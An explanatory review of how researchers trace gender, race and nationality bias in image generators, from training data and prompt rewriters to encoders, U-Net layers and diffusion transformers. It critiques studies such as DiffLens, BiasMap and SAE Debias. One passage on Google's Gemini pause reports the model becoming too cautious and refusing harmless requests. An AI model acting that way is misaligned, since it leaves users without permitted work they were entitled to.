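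A more direct test would be to count the turbans in LAION images whose captions include "Iranian person" or similar words. Stable Diffusion 2, which put turbans on 27.3% of the Iranians it generated, was trained on LAION data. If the matching training images had a similar share, the model would be copying them. If the share were much lower, researchers could then look for the cause in the text encoder, the image network and the sampling settings.

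Dehdashtian and colleagues also argue that balancing the data can't prevent every stereotype, because nobody can collect enough pictures for every combination of nationality and occupation. Their results support this concern, since Stable Diffusion 3's skew towards male doctors grew when the prompt named a nationality. Version 3 produced fewer men than version 2 for "doctor" alone, so they suspect that its developers balanced the images of doctors in general. Confirming this would require checking the training data.

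### When the training data are secret

Without the training images, $T$ is unknown and nobody outside the company can calculate the amplification. A generator that draws 90% male engineers might have reproduced the skew of training data with 90% men, amplified it from 70% or reduced it from 97%. Comparing its images with labour statistics doesn't help, because the share of men in the workforce can differ from the share in the training data.

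Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found more balanced results for Meta's Emu than for Stable Diffusion, but notes that OpenAI's secrecy about DALL-E makes it difficult to tell whether the data or the design of the models explains such differences. Companies sometimes describe the effect of their own changes, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* does when it states that less selective filtering of the training images reduced the model's bias against generating women. This fits the earlier GLIDE experiment, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison or measure the improvement.

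Open data can become inaccessible too. The published version of Seshadri and colleagues' *The Bias Amplification Paradox* notes that LAION was no longer publicly available. It adds that CLIP's training data were never public, so even a complete copy of LAION would leave part of Stable Diffusion's training unknown. LAION also distributes links rather than images, so what each copy contains depends on which websites were still online when it was downloaded. Girrbach and colleagues could retrieve about 91% of LAION-400M in 2022.

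Without releasing any pictures, a company could let outsiders compare the share of women in its training images with the share in the images its generator produces. For each occupation on a list, it could publish the number of training images and the share of women in them, before and after filtering, with separate figures for captions that mention gender and captions that don't. Outsiders would have to trust the company's labels.

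## Checking the prompt rewriter and the text encoder

Many commercial image generators first pass the user's request through a prompt rewriter, usually a language model, so the image model often doesn't receive the words the user typed. An audit of such a product measures the rewriter and the image model together, and even a full copy of the image model's training data wouldn't explain every skew in the images.

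### What companies have disclosed

Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* recounts that Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence in 2022 that DALL-E 2 was inserting words into prompts to diversify the people shown. For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI itself described how GPT-4 expanded vague requests into detailed prompts. In an early trial, images of people had tended to show young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people.

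The DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, scores several rewriting set-ups on how closely they followed the company's guidelines. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64. A second rewriting step by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly to keep the product fast. Early versions also rewrote too much, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human features to nonhuman things.

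Detailed prompts didn't remove every association, either. OpenAI asked for a concert with a female violinist beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect. The card shows only a few sample images, which illustrate the association without measuring how often it occurs.

OpenAI's documents report opposite gender skews for DALL-E 3, but they can both be correct because the prompts differed and were processed differently. The 2023 card describes a default towards women, based on early users' requests before OpenAI tuned the rewriting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports 86% men in images of individuals, based on set prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", which went through the chat model. Neither finding describes the image model alone.

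The addendum compares DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's image generation. In GPT-4o's images, 79% of the people were men. The share of white people fell from 90% with DALL-E 3 to 67% with GPT-4o. However, for 54% of the prompts, GPT-4o still produced the same gender in all 20 images. The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, because OpenAI had both replaced the image model and changed how it worked with the chat model.

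More recent system cards disclose less about demographics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited images but give no figures on gender or race. Version 2.0 introduced a "thinking mode" that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before producing the picture, which adds another step that can affect who appears in it.

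### Why Google paused Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained why in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as "football players", but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, including some historical ones. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

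The incident is an obvious example of a diversity correction going wrong, but the post doesn't say where the error occurred. It names Imagen 2 as the underlying image model and refers to "our tuning", without specifying whether that tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both.

An audit that used only neutral prompts would have missed the problem and might have given Gemini a good score. Auditors therefore also need prompts whose historical setting or wording determines who should appear. OpenAI runs such a test, with prompts like "the founding fathers". DALL-E 3's images matched the expected attributes 92% of the time, and GPT-4o's did 97% of the time.

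### Separating the rewriter from the image model

Researchers can often see how a rewriter has changed a prompt. In OpenAI's image tool, the chat model revises prompts automatically and returns the new text in a field called `revised_prompt`. In an example from the tool's documentation, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", and the revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes the Image API, which lets developers call GPT-Image 2.5 without going through a chat model.

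Other services have offered different levels of control over rewriting. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says Imagen 3 and 4 rewrote prompts by default, but developers could turn this off. The service returned the rewrite only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, and each image could have its own rewrite. An audit of Imagen 4 through this service at its default settings therefore measured the rewriter and the image model together. Google shut down these Imagen endpoints in June 2026, according to cljdoc, a software documentation site. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page says customers could read DALL-E 3's rewrites on its cloud service but couldn't turn off rewriting. Microsoft retired that model in March 2026.

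A simple calculation shows how rewriting can hide a skew. Let $r_f$, $r_m$ and $r_0$ be the shares of rewrites that specify a woman, specify a man or leave gender open. If the image model always follows an explicit gender and draws women in a share $d$ of the open cases, the share of women in the product's images is

$$W=r_f+r_0d$$

Suppose 45% of the rewrites for "a software developer" specify a woman, 35% specify a man and 20% specify neither. If the image model draws women only 10% of the time when the prompt doesn't specify gender, the product will still show $0.45+0.20\times0.10=47\%$ women. Users would see a near balance, but a developer who called the image model directly might get mostly men.

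To separate the effects, a researcher can generate four sets of images:

1. **Product images.** Send the neutral prompt through the chat product and save each image with its rewrite.
2. **Bare-prompt images.** Send the original prompt directly to the image model.
3. **Full-rewrite images.** Send the saved rewrites directly to the image model.
4. **Stripped-rewrite images.** Delete words about gender, age and ethnicity from the rewrites, then send them directly.

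The difference between the bare-prompt and full-rewrite images is the total effect of rewriting. Comparing the full-rewrite images with the stripped-rewrite images isolates the effect of the explicit demographic words. Any difference between the stripped-rewrite and bare-prompt images comes from other details in the rewrite. Plitsis and colleagues showed with an automated prompt search that such details can matter a lot. If the product images differ from the full-rewrite images, some other setting in the product also affects the images.

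Researchers without direct access to the prompt rewriter can compare images from bare prompts with images from detailed prompts that specify the clothes, pose and setting but not the gender. A detailed prompt leaves the rewriter less to add. This is weaker evidence than direct access would give, because the details themselves can change who appears.

Researchers should also record the date of each test, because hidden instructions can change quickly. Popular AI (2026), in *ChatGPT image bias*, reports that in December 2023 Derek Leben extracted instructions telling GPT-4 to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone by the following month. The results of an audit run while it was in force would have reflected the rule more than DALL-E 3 itself.

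### Is "nurse" closer to "female nurse"?

Even if the final prompt leaves gender open, the text encoder's vectors for it may not. To test this, a researcher can encode "a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a female nurse" and "a photo of a male nurse", then compare cosine similarities:

$$g=\cos(e_{\text{nurse}},e_{\text{female nurse}})-\cos(e_{\text{nurse}},e_{\text{male nurse}})$$

If the similarities are 0.93 and 0.90, $g$ is 0.03, so the neutral prompt is closer to the female version. But adding "female" might change any prompt less than adding "male" does, so the researcher should repeat the test with "person" and many other occupations for comparison. The researcher should also try other wordings, such as "a woman who works as a nurse". The test should use the vectors that the image network receives. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a vector for every token, so testing only CLIP's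 single summary vector could miss something.

The result may also reflect caption writers' habit of mentioning gender mainly when it is unexpected. "Male nurse" and "female nurse" then appear in different contexts, so some of the distance between the phrases may have little to do with what nurses look like.

*MoESD* (2024), which presents a method for reducing gender bias, reports a clear boundary in Stable Diffusion's text vectors between occupations associated with men and those associated with women, and concludes that correcting the U-Net alone isn't enough. But the two groups of jobs also differ in other ways. If one contains mostly caring work and the other mostly technical work, even an encoder with no gender association could separate them.

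Nor does a real gender difference in the vectors show that the image network uses it. In a U-Net's cross-attention layers, the keys and values come from multiplying each text vector by weight matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. If $\delta$ is the part of the "nurse" vector that makes it more feminine, its contribution is

$$W_K\delta \quad\text{and}\quad W_V\delta$$

If both are zero, the network ignores that part, even if it looks large in a similarity test. The matrices can also magnify a very small $\delta$. To find out what the network does with the difference, a researcher has to change the text vectors, keep the network fixed and look at the images.

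### Changing the instructions around the prompt

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, which use a language model as the text encoder. The language model receives the user's prompt together with a system prompt, a fixed instruction to elaborate on properties such as colour and composition. The image network then takes the language model's internal vectors as input, so an auditor has no rewritten prompt to read.

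The team changed the text in several ways and left the image network unchanged. The table shows the average bias for neutral occupation prompts, across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Bias ranges from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1, when only one group appears.

| Text given to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
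| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten, default system prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Fairness instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the text vectors, and far fewer gendered terms appeared when the team decoded the vectors into words. But this had almost no effect on who appeared in the images. Across the full benchmark, the gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.917 for Qwen-Image and rose from 0.906 to 0.916 for SANA1.5.

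The individually written instructions, a method called FairPro, had a clearer effect, cutting the gender score to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and 0.771 for SANA1.5. This shows that the text side can influence the skew, but not that the default system prompt caused it, since deleting that prompt hardly helped. The fixed fairness instruction made the scores worse for both models, as general requests for diversity sometimes do.

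Park, An and colleagues also found that the demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the images 64% of the time, and take this as evidence that bias passes from one to the other. That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 75% of the texts and 75% of the images were masculine, the two would agree on gender 62.5% of the time even if they were unrelated.

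Their benchmark covers eight generators, and the four that use language models to process prompts were more skewed on average than the four that don't. But the generators also differ in their training images and image networks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the language models caused the difference.

### Suppressing gender features with SAE Debias

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) presents SAE Debias, a method that edits the text vectors directly. It works on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL without retraining the image network.

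The team first ran 257,478 short biographies through each model's text encoder. The biographies come from a data set called Bias in Bios, which covers 28 occupations and infers each person's gender from pronouns. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations, with 32 active features at a time for the older models and 64 for SDXL. For each occupation $P$, the team then averaged the features separately for men and women and took the difference:

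$$\Delta h^{(P)}=\mu^{(P)}_{\text{male}}-\mu^{(P)}_{\text{female}}$$

During generation, the method shifts the vector $z$ for the occupation word along this direction:

$$z_{\text{new}}=z+W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\gamma\,\Delta h^{(P)}\bigr)$$

$W_{\text{dec}}$ converts features back into the encoder's activations, and $\gamma$ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the method blends the known directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new occupation's features.

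As printed, the formula moves every occupation away from the male average and towards the female one. That would reduce the skew for engineers but increase it for nurses. The reported skew score wouldn't show this, because it is the share of whichever gender is in the majority, averaged over occupations.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues generated ten images for each of 83 occupations and used a question-answering model to label gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the skew score fell from 85.18% to 83.49%. This difference of 14 images out of 830 could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives no margin of error. With ten images per occupation, a generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would score about 62%, so most of the skew remained.

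SAE Debias also had a small effect, in absolute terms, on prompts that named a gender. It reduced the share of cases in which version 1.4 produced the wrong gender from 0.84% to 0.06%.

SDXL's skew fell by more than 6%, but its Inception Score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied images are, also dropped, from 13.79 to 10.25. The original SDXL made no errors when the prompt specified a gender. The edited version did, scoring 1.81 on a measure that combines the overall error rate with the gap between men and women. The paper concludes that the method preserves quality, which is fair for the three older models but not for SDXL. SDXL also has a second text encoder, which the team left unchanged, so some gender information could still have reached the image network through it.

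These results don't rule out the text encoder as a source of the skew, because the edit may have been too weak or may have pushed some occupations the wrong way. The results do show that suppressing the gender features found in the encoder isn't enough to remove the skew from the images.

### How much does the image network add?

One reason to correct the text side is that the text encoder is usually smaller than the image network and developers can retrain it separately. *LightFair* (2025) retrains the encoder for Stable Diffusion and reports that a less biased encoder leads to less biased images. FairImagen more than tripled the gender parity score without changing the image network, a much larger effect than SAE Debias had. This is good evidence that text-side changes can correct a large part of the skew.

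However, *LightFair* also found that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias. It argues that the network adds little bias of its own when the prompt specifies the attribute. That shows the network can follow an instruction, but any default it has would matter when a neutral prompt leaves gender unspecified. Critics of text-side correction, such as Chen and colleagues, are concerned about this default.

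One of the comparisons by Wu and colleagues supports the critics. An earlier method called Prompt Debias tries to remove gender from the text vectors with a mathematical projection. With this method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew men in 99.6% of cases where the prompt asked for a woman, and nearly every neutral prompt also produced a single gender. If the projection had left the vectors neutral, this would mean the image network defaulted very strongly to men. But the projection may have moved the vectors towards "man", or produced vectors unlike any the network was trained on. In version 2.1, the same method gave a skew of 76.6%, lower than SAE Debias's 82.5%, although the model drew the wrong gender in 11% of cases where the prompt specified one.

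How much each of CLIP's two encoders contributes to gender bias also varies from model to model. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find and switch off gender features in CLIP's text encoder, its image encoder or both. It then had CLIP search a set of face photographs for various occupations and measured how far the results were from gender balance. In a smaller CLIP model, editing the text encoder cut the skew from 33.5 to 16.2, while editing the image encoder cut it to 21.5. In a larger one, the text edit cut it only from 31.5 to 27.6, while the image edit cut it to 20.4. These numbers don't apply to image generators, because this was a search task and CLIP's image encoder isn't a denoising network, but they are a reason not to assume that a text-side correction will work equally well in every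 model.

An image network trained on one text encoder's vectors can't use another's without further training, so replacing the encoder alone isn't a clean test of its effect. When Stable Diffusion changed encoders in version 2, the share of men in Gupta and Brown's audit stayed the same, but the developers had also retrained the image network, so the result doesn't show that the encoder is irrelevant.

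A more practical test is to mix the vectors for "male nurse" and "female nurse" in different proportions and generate a few hundred images from each mixture:

$$e(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{male nurse}}+\alpha\,e_{\text{female nurse}}$$

The researcher would then do the same for engineers. If an equal mixture produced mostly female nurses and mostly male engineers, the skew could come from the image network's default for each job or from gender associations in the parts of the vectors that represent "nurse" and "engineer", but not from the explicit gender words.

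Retraining can separate these explanations. The experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues showed that skewed text vectors can produce a stereotype even when the images are balanced. The reverse experiment would use skewed images and text vectors with no gender association. Face generators that take no prompt can also become skewed, so both sources are possible, but it is not yet clear how much each contributes in a particular generator. This is harder to determine in a diffusion transformer, where the partly formed image also changes the text vectors.

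## Looking inside U-Net models and at the timing of generation

Researchers can also look for the step in generation at which a turban or a beard appears, and for the layers of the image network that control it. Changing the prompt's vectors and looking only at the finished pictures does not show what happens in between.

### When stereotyped details appear

OASIS, the toolbox that includes the stereotype score, tracks the timing with a Stereotype Propagation Index. Dehdashtian and colleagues designed it for models that add a velocity $v$ to the noisy image $x_t$ at each step $t$. To follow age in a picture of "an Iranian person", they run the network on the same noisy image with three texts: the prompt $c$, a description of an old person $d^+$ and a description of a young person $d^-$. The difference between the last two velocities gives a direction from young to old. The index is the cosine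 similarity between this direction and the velocity for the actual prompt:

$$\mathrm{SPI}(A,t)=\cos\bigl(v(x_t,t,c),\;v(x_t,t,d^+)-v(x_t,t,d^-)\bigr)$$

The value is positive when the step moves the picture towards attribute $A$ and negative when it moves the picture away.

In one picture of an Iranian person, age and beard formed within the first three steps and gender emerged at step 7. After step 20, these attributes hardly changed. FLUX.1 moved strongly towards beards, traditional clothes and sombreros in its first step. Most of the published curves follow a single image, but an average over 100 images of Iranians from Stable Diffusion 3 also showed a large early move towards turbans. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured the index only on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, both diffusion transformers, so these results don't establish the timing in a U-Net.

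The index also ignores the size of each step, so a high value doesn't mean that the step added a lot of beard. Step 20 isn't necessarily early, either. *Strike a POSE* used 28 steps for FLUX.1, and step 20 would be well past the middle of a run that long. The results for the first seven steps are more informative.

Dehdashtian and colleagues then extended the first step's velocity to the end of the run. For "an Iranian person", the resulting pictures showed a turban and a beard even when the finished image had neither. They conclude that the models are predisposed towards stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the models are trained to minimise average error. At the first step, the latent is pure noise, so the prediction with the lowest average error is the average of all pictures that fit the prompt, $\mathbb{E}[x\mid c]$.

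In FLUX.1's images, 38% of Iranians wear turbans, so an average of its pictures of Iranians would contain a faint turban. Its early predictions for Mexicans contain a faded sombrero. First-step predictions are therefore a quick way to see a model's typical picture, but they show little that a count of the finished images doesn't.

### Timing in U-Nets

Studies of U-Nets also find that large features form early. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) edited the latent of Stable Diffusion 2.1 at different steps. Gender, pose and background usually changed when the edit came at $0.8T$ or $0.7T$, about 20% to 30% of the way through generation, which starts from pure noise at $T$. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow concepts over the steps. *DifFRACT* (2026),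 which presents a method for tracing features through a diffusion model, summarises that paper's result as composition forming in the first steps and style in the middle ones.

Switching the prompt partway through is a stronger test, because it shows whether later steps can undo what earlier ones did. *Strike a POSE* switched from a prompt for a man to one for a woman. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a U-Net, and in the transformers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, the gender requested after the switch appeared in only 50% to 81% of images. PixArt-Σ, another transformer, was an exception because gender formed later. These prompts all named a gender, so the test doesn't show at what point in generation a neutral prompt for a nurse leads to a picture of a woman.

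Some stereotyped details form later. *Strike a POSE* also tested a correction that follows the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions during the early steps. It removed 79% to 97% of the gap between men and women in a combined score for posture, activity and held objects, but only 13% to 28% of the gap in expression and clothing. Roos and colleagues suggest adding fresh noise in the early steps to reduce bias, but this may reduce bias in expression less than bias in posture.

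In one sense, the gender is fixed before the first step, because the prompt and the seed together determine the picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for starting noise that leads to a person of a chosen race and gender when the prompt specifies neither. Researchers can measure when the attribute becomes readable inside the network and when a new prompt can no longer change it, and these moments may differ. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the probes didn't clearly beat guessing until step 15. But they averaged the activations over the whole image, so the probes could have missed earlier clues in one part of it.

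### Searching for words tied to a group

OASIS also has a method called StOP (Stereotypes from Optimized Prompts), which searches for words that the model associates with a group:

1. A program sorts the generated images of, for example, Iranians into clusters with similar CLIP vectors. The researchers pick a cluster that visibly shares a stereotype.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1, continues the phrase "This is a photo of" with different pairs of tokens.
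3. The program keeps the captions whose CLIP vectors are closest, on average, to those of the images in the cluster.
4. The researchers give one of the best captions to FLUX.1 and compare the new pictures with the originals.

The captions for Iranians included "Imam" and "Sheikh", and those for Mexicans included "brero", a fragment of "sombrero". For Americans, the search found "Democrat" and "border ambassador". FLUX.1's pictures for these captions resembled its pictures for the nationalities. Dehdashtian and colleagues take this as evidence that the model internally associates the nationalities with the stereotypes.

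However, StOP does not examine the inside of FLUX.1. It uses CLIP to find captions for finished pictures that the researchers have already chosen for showing a stereotype. A cluster of pictures of old men in turbans would probably produce the word "Imam" whichever generator had made them. The last step shows that FLUX.1 draws similar men for "Imam", as any generator that can depict an imam should, but it does not show that "Iranian" leads to "Imam" inside the model. The automated search by Plitsis and colleagues is more closely tied to the generator because it uses the generator's own activations. StOP is still useful for finding stereotypes that nobody has listed.

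### Where the occupation and the gender overlap

Researchers can look for the source of a stereotype in a U-Net's cross-attention layers. A cross-attention map shows how much each region of the picture draws on a particular word. To make one, a program adds up each region's attention weights for that word over all layers and steps, then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a picture of a nurse, the map for "nurse" might be brightest over the uniform.

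Researchers can also make a map for a word that isn't in the prompt. They encode a second text that contains the word and match its keys against the image's queries from the original run, which leaves the picture unchanged. Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, used this technique on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each picture of a nurse, they made one map for "nurse" and one for "gender", and kept the brightest 30% of each. They then measured the overlap as the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one:

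$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{nurse}}\cap M_{\text{gender}}|}{|M_{\text{nurse}}\cup M_{\text{gender}}|}$$

The overlap averaged 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race across 20 occupations, with 100 images each. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this overlap as a hidden bias that remains even when a generator produces equal numbers of men and women.

These figures should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is $0.09/0.51\approx0.18$ for two random regions that each cover 30% of a picture. But the prompts asked for faces, and both words describe the person. If both regions fell at random within a person who fills half the picture, the expected overlap would be about 0.43. An overlap of 0.363 could therefore mean only that "nurse" and "gender" both relate to the person rather than the background. The map also uses the word "gender" instead of "man" or "woman", so it can't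 show the direction of a stereotype.

The published results for individual occupations give further reason for doubt. Journalists had an overlap of 0.434, although the generator drew the two genders almost equally (51% and 49%). Mechanics had an overlap of only 0.175, about what random regions would give, although 94% were of the same gender. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between the overlap and the gender gap is about −0.3, so occupations with a larger overlap didn't tend to have a larger gender gap.

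Chakraborty and colleagues also built a correction that pushes the two regions apart during generation. It cut the overlap for gender from 0.363 to 0.215, but the average gap between the shares of men and women fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. FairDiffusion, an earlier method, cut the gap to 0.14, while the overlap rose to 0.393. For race, BiasMap's correction reduced the gap much more, from 0.82 to 0.38. Adding it to another method, ITI-GEN, cut the overlap from 0.403 to 0.229 but left the gap almost unchanged. The race results also appear to contain a copying error, because the race gaps listed for FairDiffusion combined with BiasMap are identical to the gender gaps in all 20 occupations.

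BiasMap's correction also did little to reduce differences in how the generator depicts men and women. In *Strike a POSE*, some of the same researchers applied the correction to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and found that it removed only 9% of the occupation-specific gap in posture, activity and objects.

The overlap varies with depth. In five occupations, Chakraborty and colleagues found values of up to 0.48 in the first, high-resolution layers. The overlap fell to between 0.15 and 0.19 near the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the U-Net, and rose again as the network enlarged the image. Editing the bottleneck still worked very well for gender, which would be surprising if the overlap showed where gender skew arises.

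### Editing the bottleneck with DiffLens

DiffLens, the method in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, finds features in the bottleneck and changes their strength. In Stable Diffusion, it works in three steps.

The team generated 100,000 portraits from prompts that combined an occupation with a gender, age or race, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck's activations $h$. The autoencoder separates these into 5,120 features $s$ and sets all but the strongest few to zero. It uses the same features at every step of generation.

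**Score each feature.** A small classifier reads the bottleneck and estimates the probability $F$ that the picture shows, for example, a man. DiffLens then gradually moves the features from a baseline $s'$ to their actual values and adds up how much feature $i$ contributes to the change in that probability:

$$S_i=(s_i-s'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(s'+\alpha(s-s')\bigr)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

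If a feature rises from 0 to 2 and each unit adds 0.1 to the probability on average, its score is 0.2. The program totals the scores over 1,000 images and keeps the features with the highest totals. In the paper's ablation, choosing features this way reduced bias far more than choosing the most active ones.

**Scale the top features.** During generation, DiffLens multiplies the chosen features by a constant. The constant is 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". It then adds only the resulting change to the original activations:

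$$h_{\text{new}}=h+W_{\text{dec}}(s_{\text{new}}-s)$$

As in SAE Debias, $W_{\text{dec}}$ converts features back into activations. Because the method adds only the change, it keeps any detail that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

The team tested DiffLens on images of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 images for each occupation. The table gives the average distance from equal shares for DiffLens and four other methods. Three of the other methods also edit the bottleneck, and the fourth retrains part of the model.

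| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Latent Direction (bottleneck) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| H-Distribution (bottleneck) | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Editing (bottleneck) | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |

A gender distance of 0.564 means that about 90% of the people shown are one gender, and 0.046 means about 53% are. The race result is much weaker. If the three other groups had equal shares, a fall from 0.558 to 0.401 would mean that the share of white people fell from about 73% to 60%.

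The weak result for race doesn't mean that the bottleneck lacks information about it, because Latent Direction edits the same layer and reached 0.175. The DiffLens team suggests that race is harder to evaluate and that unbalanced data may have made training unstable. Scaling could also be part of the problem, because if a feature for Indian people is at zero in a picture of a white doctor, multiplying it by 1.5 leaves it at zero.

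The difficulty also varies between models. In P2, a face generator that takes no prompt, DiffLens reduced the distance for race from 0.718 to 0.447, a larger drop than in Stable Diffusion. But for age, the distance fell only from 0.592 to 0.401.

### A source of stereotypes or a way to draw a man

DiffLens produces an even split through a random choice made outside the network. For each batch of images, the program picks a class at random, such as "male" or "female", with each class equally likely, and scales up the features for that class. If this reliably produced the chosen gender, the shares would be close to equal whatever caused the original skew. The gender and age results therefore show that the features can control the generator's output, but not that they cause the stereotype.

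The "mustache" feature is likely to be active whenever the model draws a man with a mustache, whether the prompt is "firefighter" or "a man with a mustache". Like "short hair", it seems to be part of how the model draws men. The source of the stereotype would be whatever makes the feature more active for "firefighter" than for "nurse" when neither prompt specifies a gender.

"Side pose" is different because a man doesn't have to stand sideways to be recognisable as a man. The model appears to have learned that older men often pose this way, which could itself be a stereotype. *Strike a POSE* similarly treats facial hair as a sign of the requested gender, but posture as part of how the generator depicts that person. A method that changed someone's gender by changing their pose could balance the numbers of men and women while reinforcing a stereotype about how they stand. DiffLens can change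 "side pose" and gender separately, so a developer could avoid this.

DiffLens trained its autoencoder and classifier using prompts that named gender, age or race, so it looked for features that distinguish men from women when the prompt specifies gender. A model might determine gender differently when the prompt leaves it open.

Zaleska and colleagues tested this by training probes to tell whether the activations behind a picture of a man came from the prompt "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a person". The probes were right 62% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for defaults and explicit requests. But the probes may have detected some other difference between the pictures, such as one prompt producing more close-ups.

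Their steering results suggest that the two cases have a lot in common. Directions learned from neutral prompts reduced the gender distance to 0.089, and those learned from explicit prompts reduced it to 0.087. Features found with explicit prompts can therefore still correct a default, which helps explain why DiffLens works but not why the default arose.

### Other layers and moving features

The DiffLens team chose the bottleneck in advance to allow a fair comparison with earlier methods, so the method's success there doesn't show that other layers matter less. Zaleska and colleagues compared many layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated pictures of "a person", labelled them with a classifier and trained a probe on each layer to predict the label. The probes worked best around the middle of the network. They also worked better after self-attention layers, where regions of the image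 exchange information, than after cross-attention layers.

They then steered the same blocks of the network after one kind of layer or the other. The table shows how far the results remained from equal shares.

| Steering applied after | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |

Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention turns random differences in the starting noise into a consistent image of a person. For example, if one region begins to look like long hair and another like lipstick, self-attention could combine these features into a picture of a woman.

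This is good evidence that self-attention layers are an effective place to steer, but weaker evidence that the choice originates there, because activations after a self-attention layer also contain information from earlier layers. Retraining also gave mixed results. Changing the self-attention layers worked better than changing the cross-attention layers for gender (0.463 compared with 0.535), but worse for age (0.770 compared with 0.681) and race (0.524 compared with 0.449).

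Control may also be spread over many layers. Zaleska and colleagues tried to make SDXL draw Barack Obama when prompted for "the USA president". They succeeded in 83% of cases when they steered the 20 most informative of the model's 70 self-attention layers, and in 51% when they steered 20 random ones. Some of those pictures may have shown Obama even without steering, because he is one of the presidents SDXL usually draws for this prompt.

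The location of a concept in the model can change during generation. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps to follow the same features throughout. Concepts appeared mainly in the earliest block at first and shifted towards intermediate and later blocks as the image became clearer. A researcher who examines one block at one step could miss a feature that is active elsewhere, so any claim about location should specify both the block and the step.

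In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the words of a prompt can reach the U-Net only through cross-attention. If a researcher generates a nurse and an engineer from the same seed and with the same settings, both runs begin with identical noise, so any difference in gender between the two must begin with information that enters through cross-attention, even though self-attention may assemble the face.

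## Looking inside diffusion transformers and unified multimodal models

Methods such as DiffLens and BiasMap rely on a U-Net's bottleneck or its separate cross-attention layers, but diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have neither. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), a study of the newer FLUX.2, points out that text and image do not meet at a single layer.

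Attention maps transfer better. The shared attention weights form one large table, which *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) divides into four blocks, with $c$ for text and $x$ for image:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A^{cc}&A^{cx}\\A^{xc}&A^{xx}\end{pmatrix}$$

The block $A^{xc}$ contains the attention from image tokens to text tokens, so it corresponds to cross-attention in a U-Net. A researcher could use it to make an attention map for "nurse", much as BiasMap does. But the block $A^{cx}$, which contains the attention from text tokens to image tokens, has no counterpart in a U-Net. After a few layers, the vector for "nurse" also contains information about the picture, so its map no longer describes the word alone.

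Image tokens can also attend to words the user never typed. FLUX.2 wraps each prompt in a fixed instruction before encoding it. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that 92% of the attention from image tokens to text went to this wrapper, and that the word "that" often received more attention than any other token. An attention map for "nurse" in FLUX.2 would therefore miss most of the attention from the image to the text.

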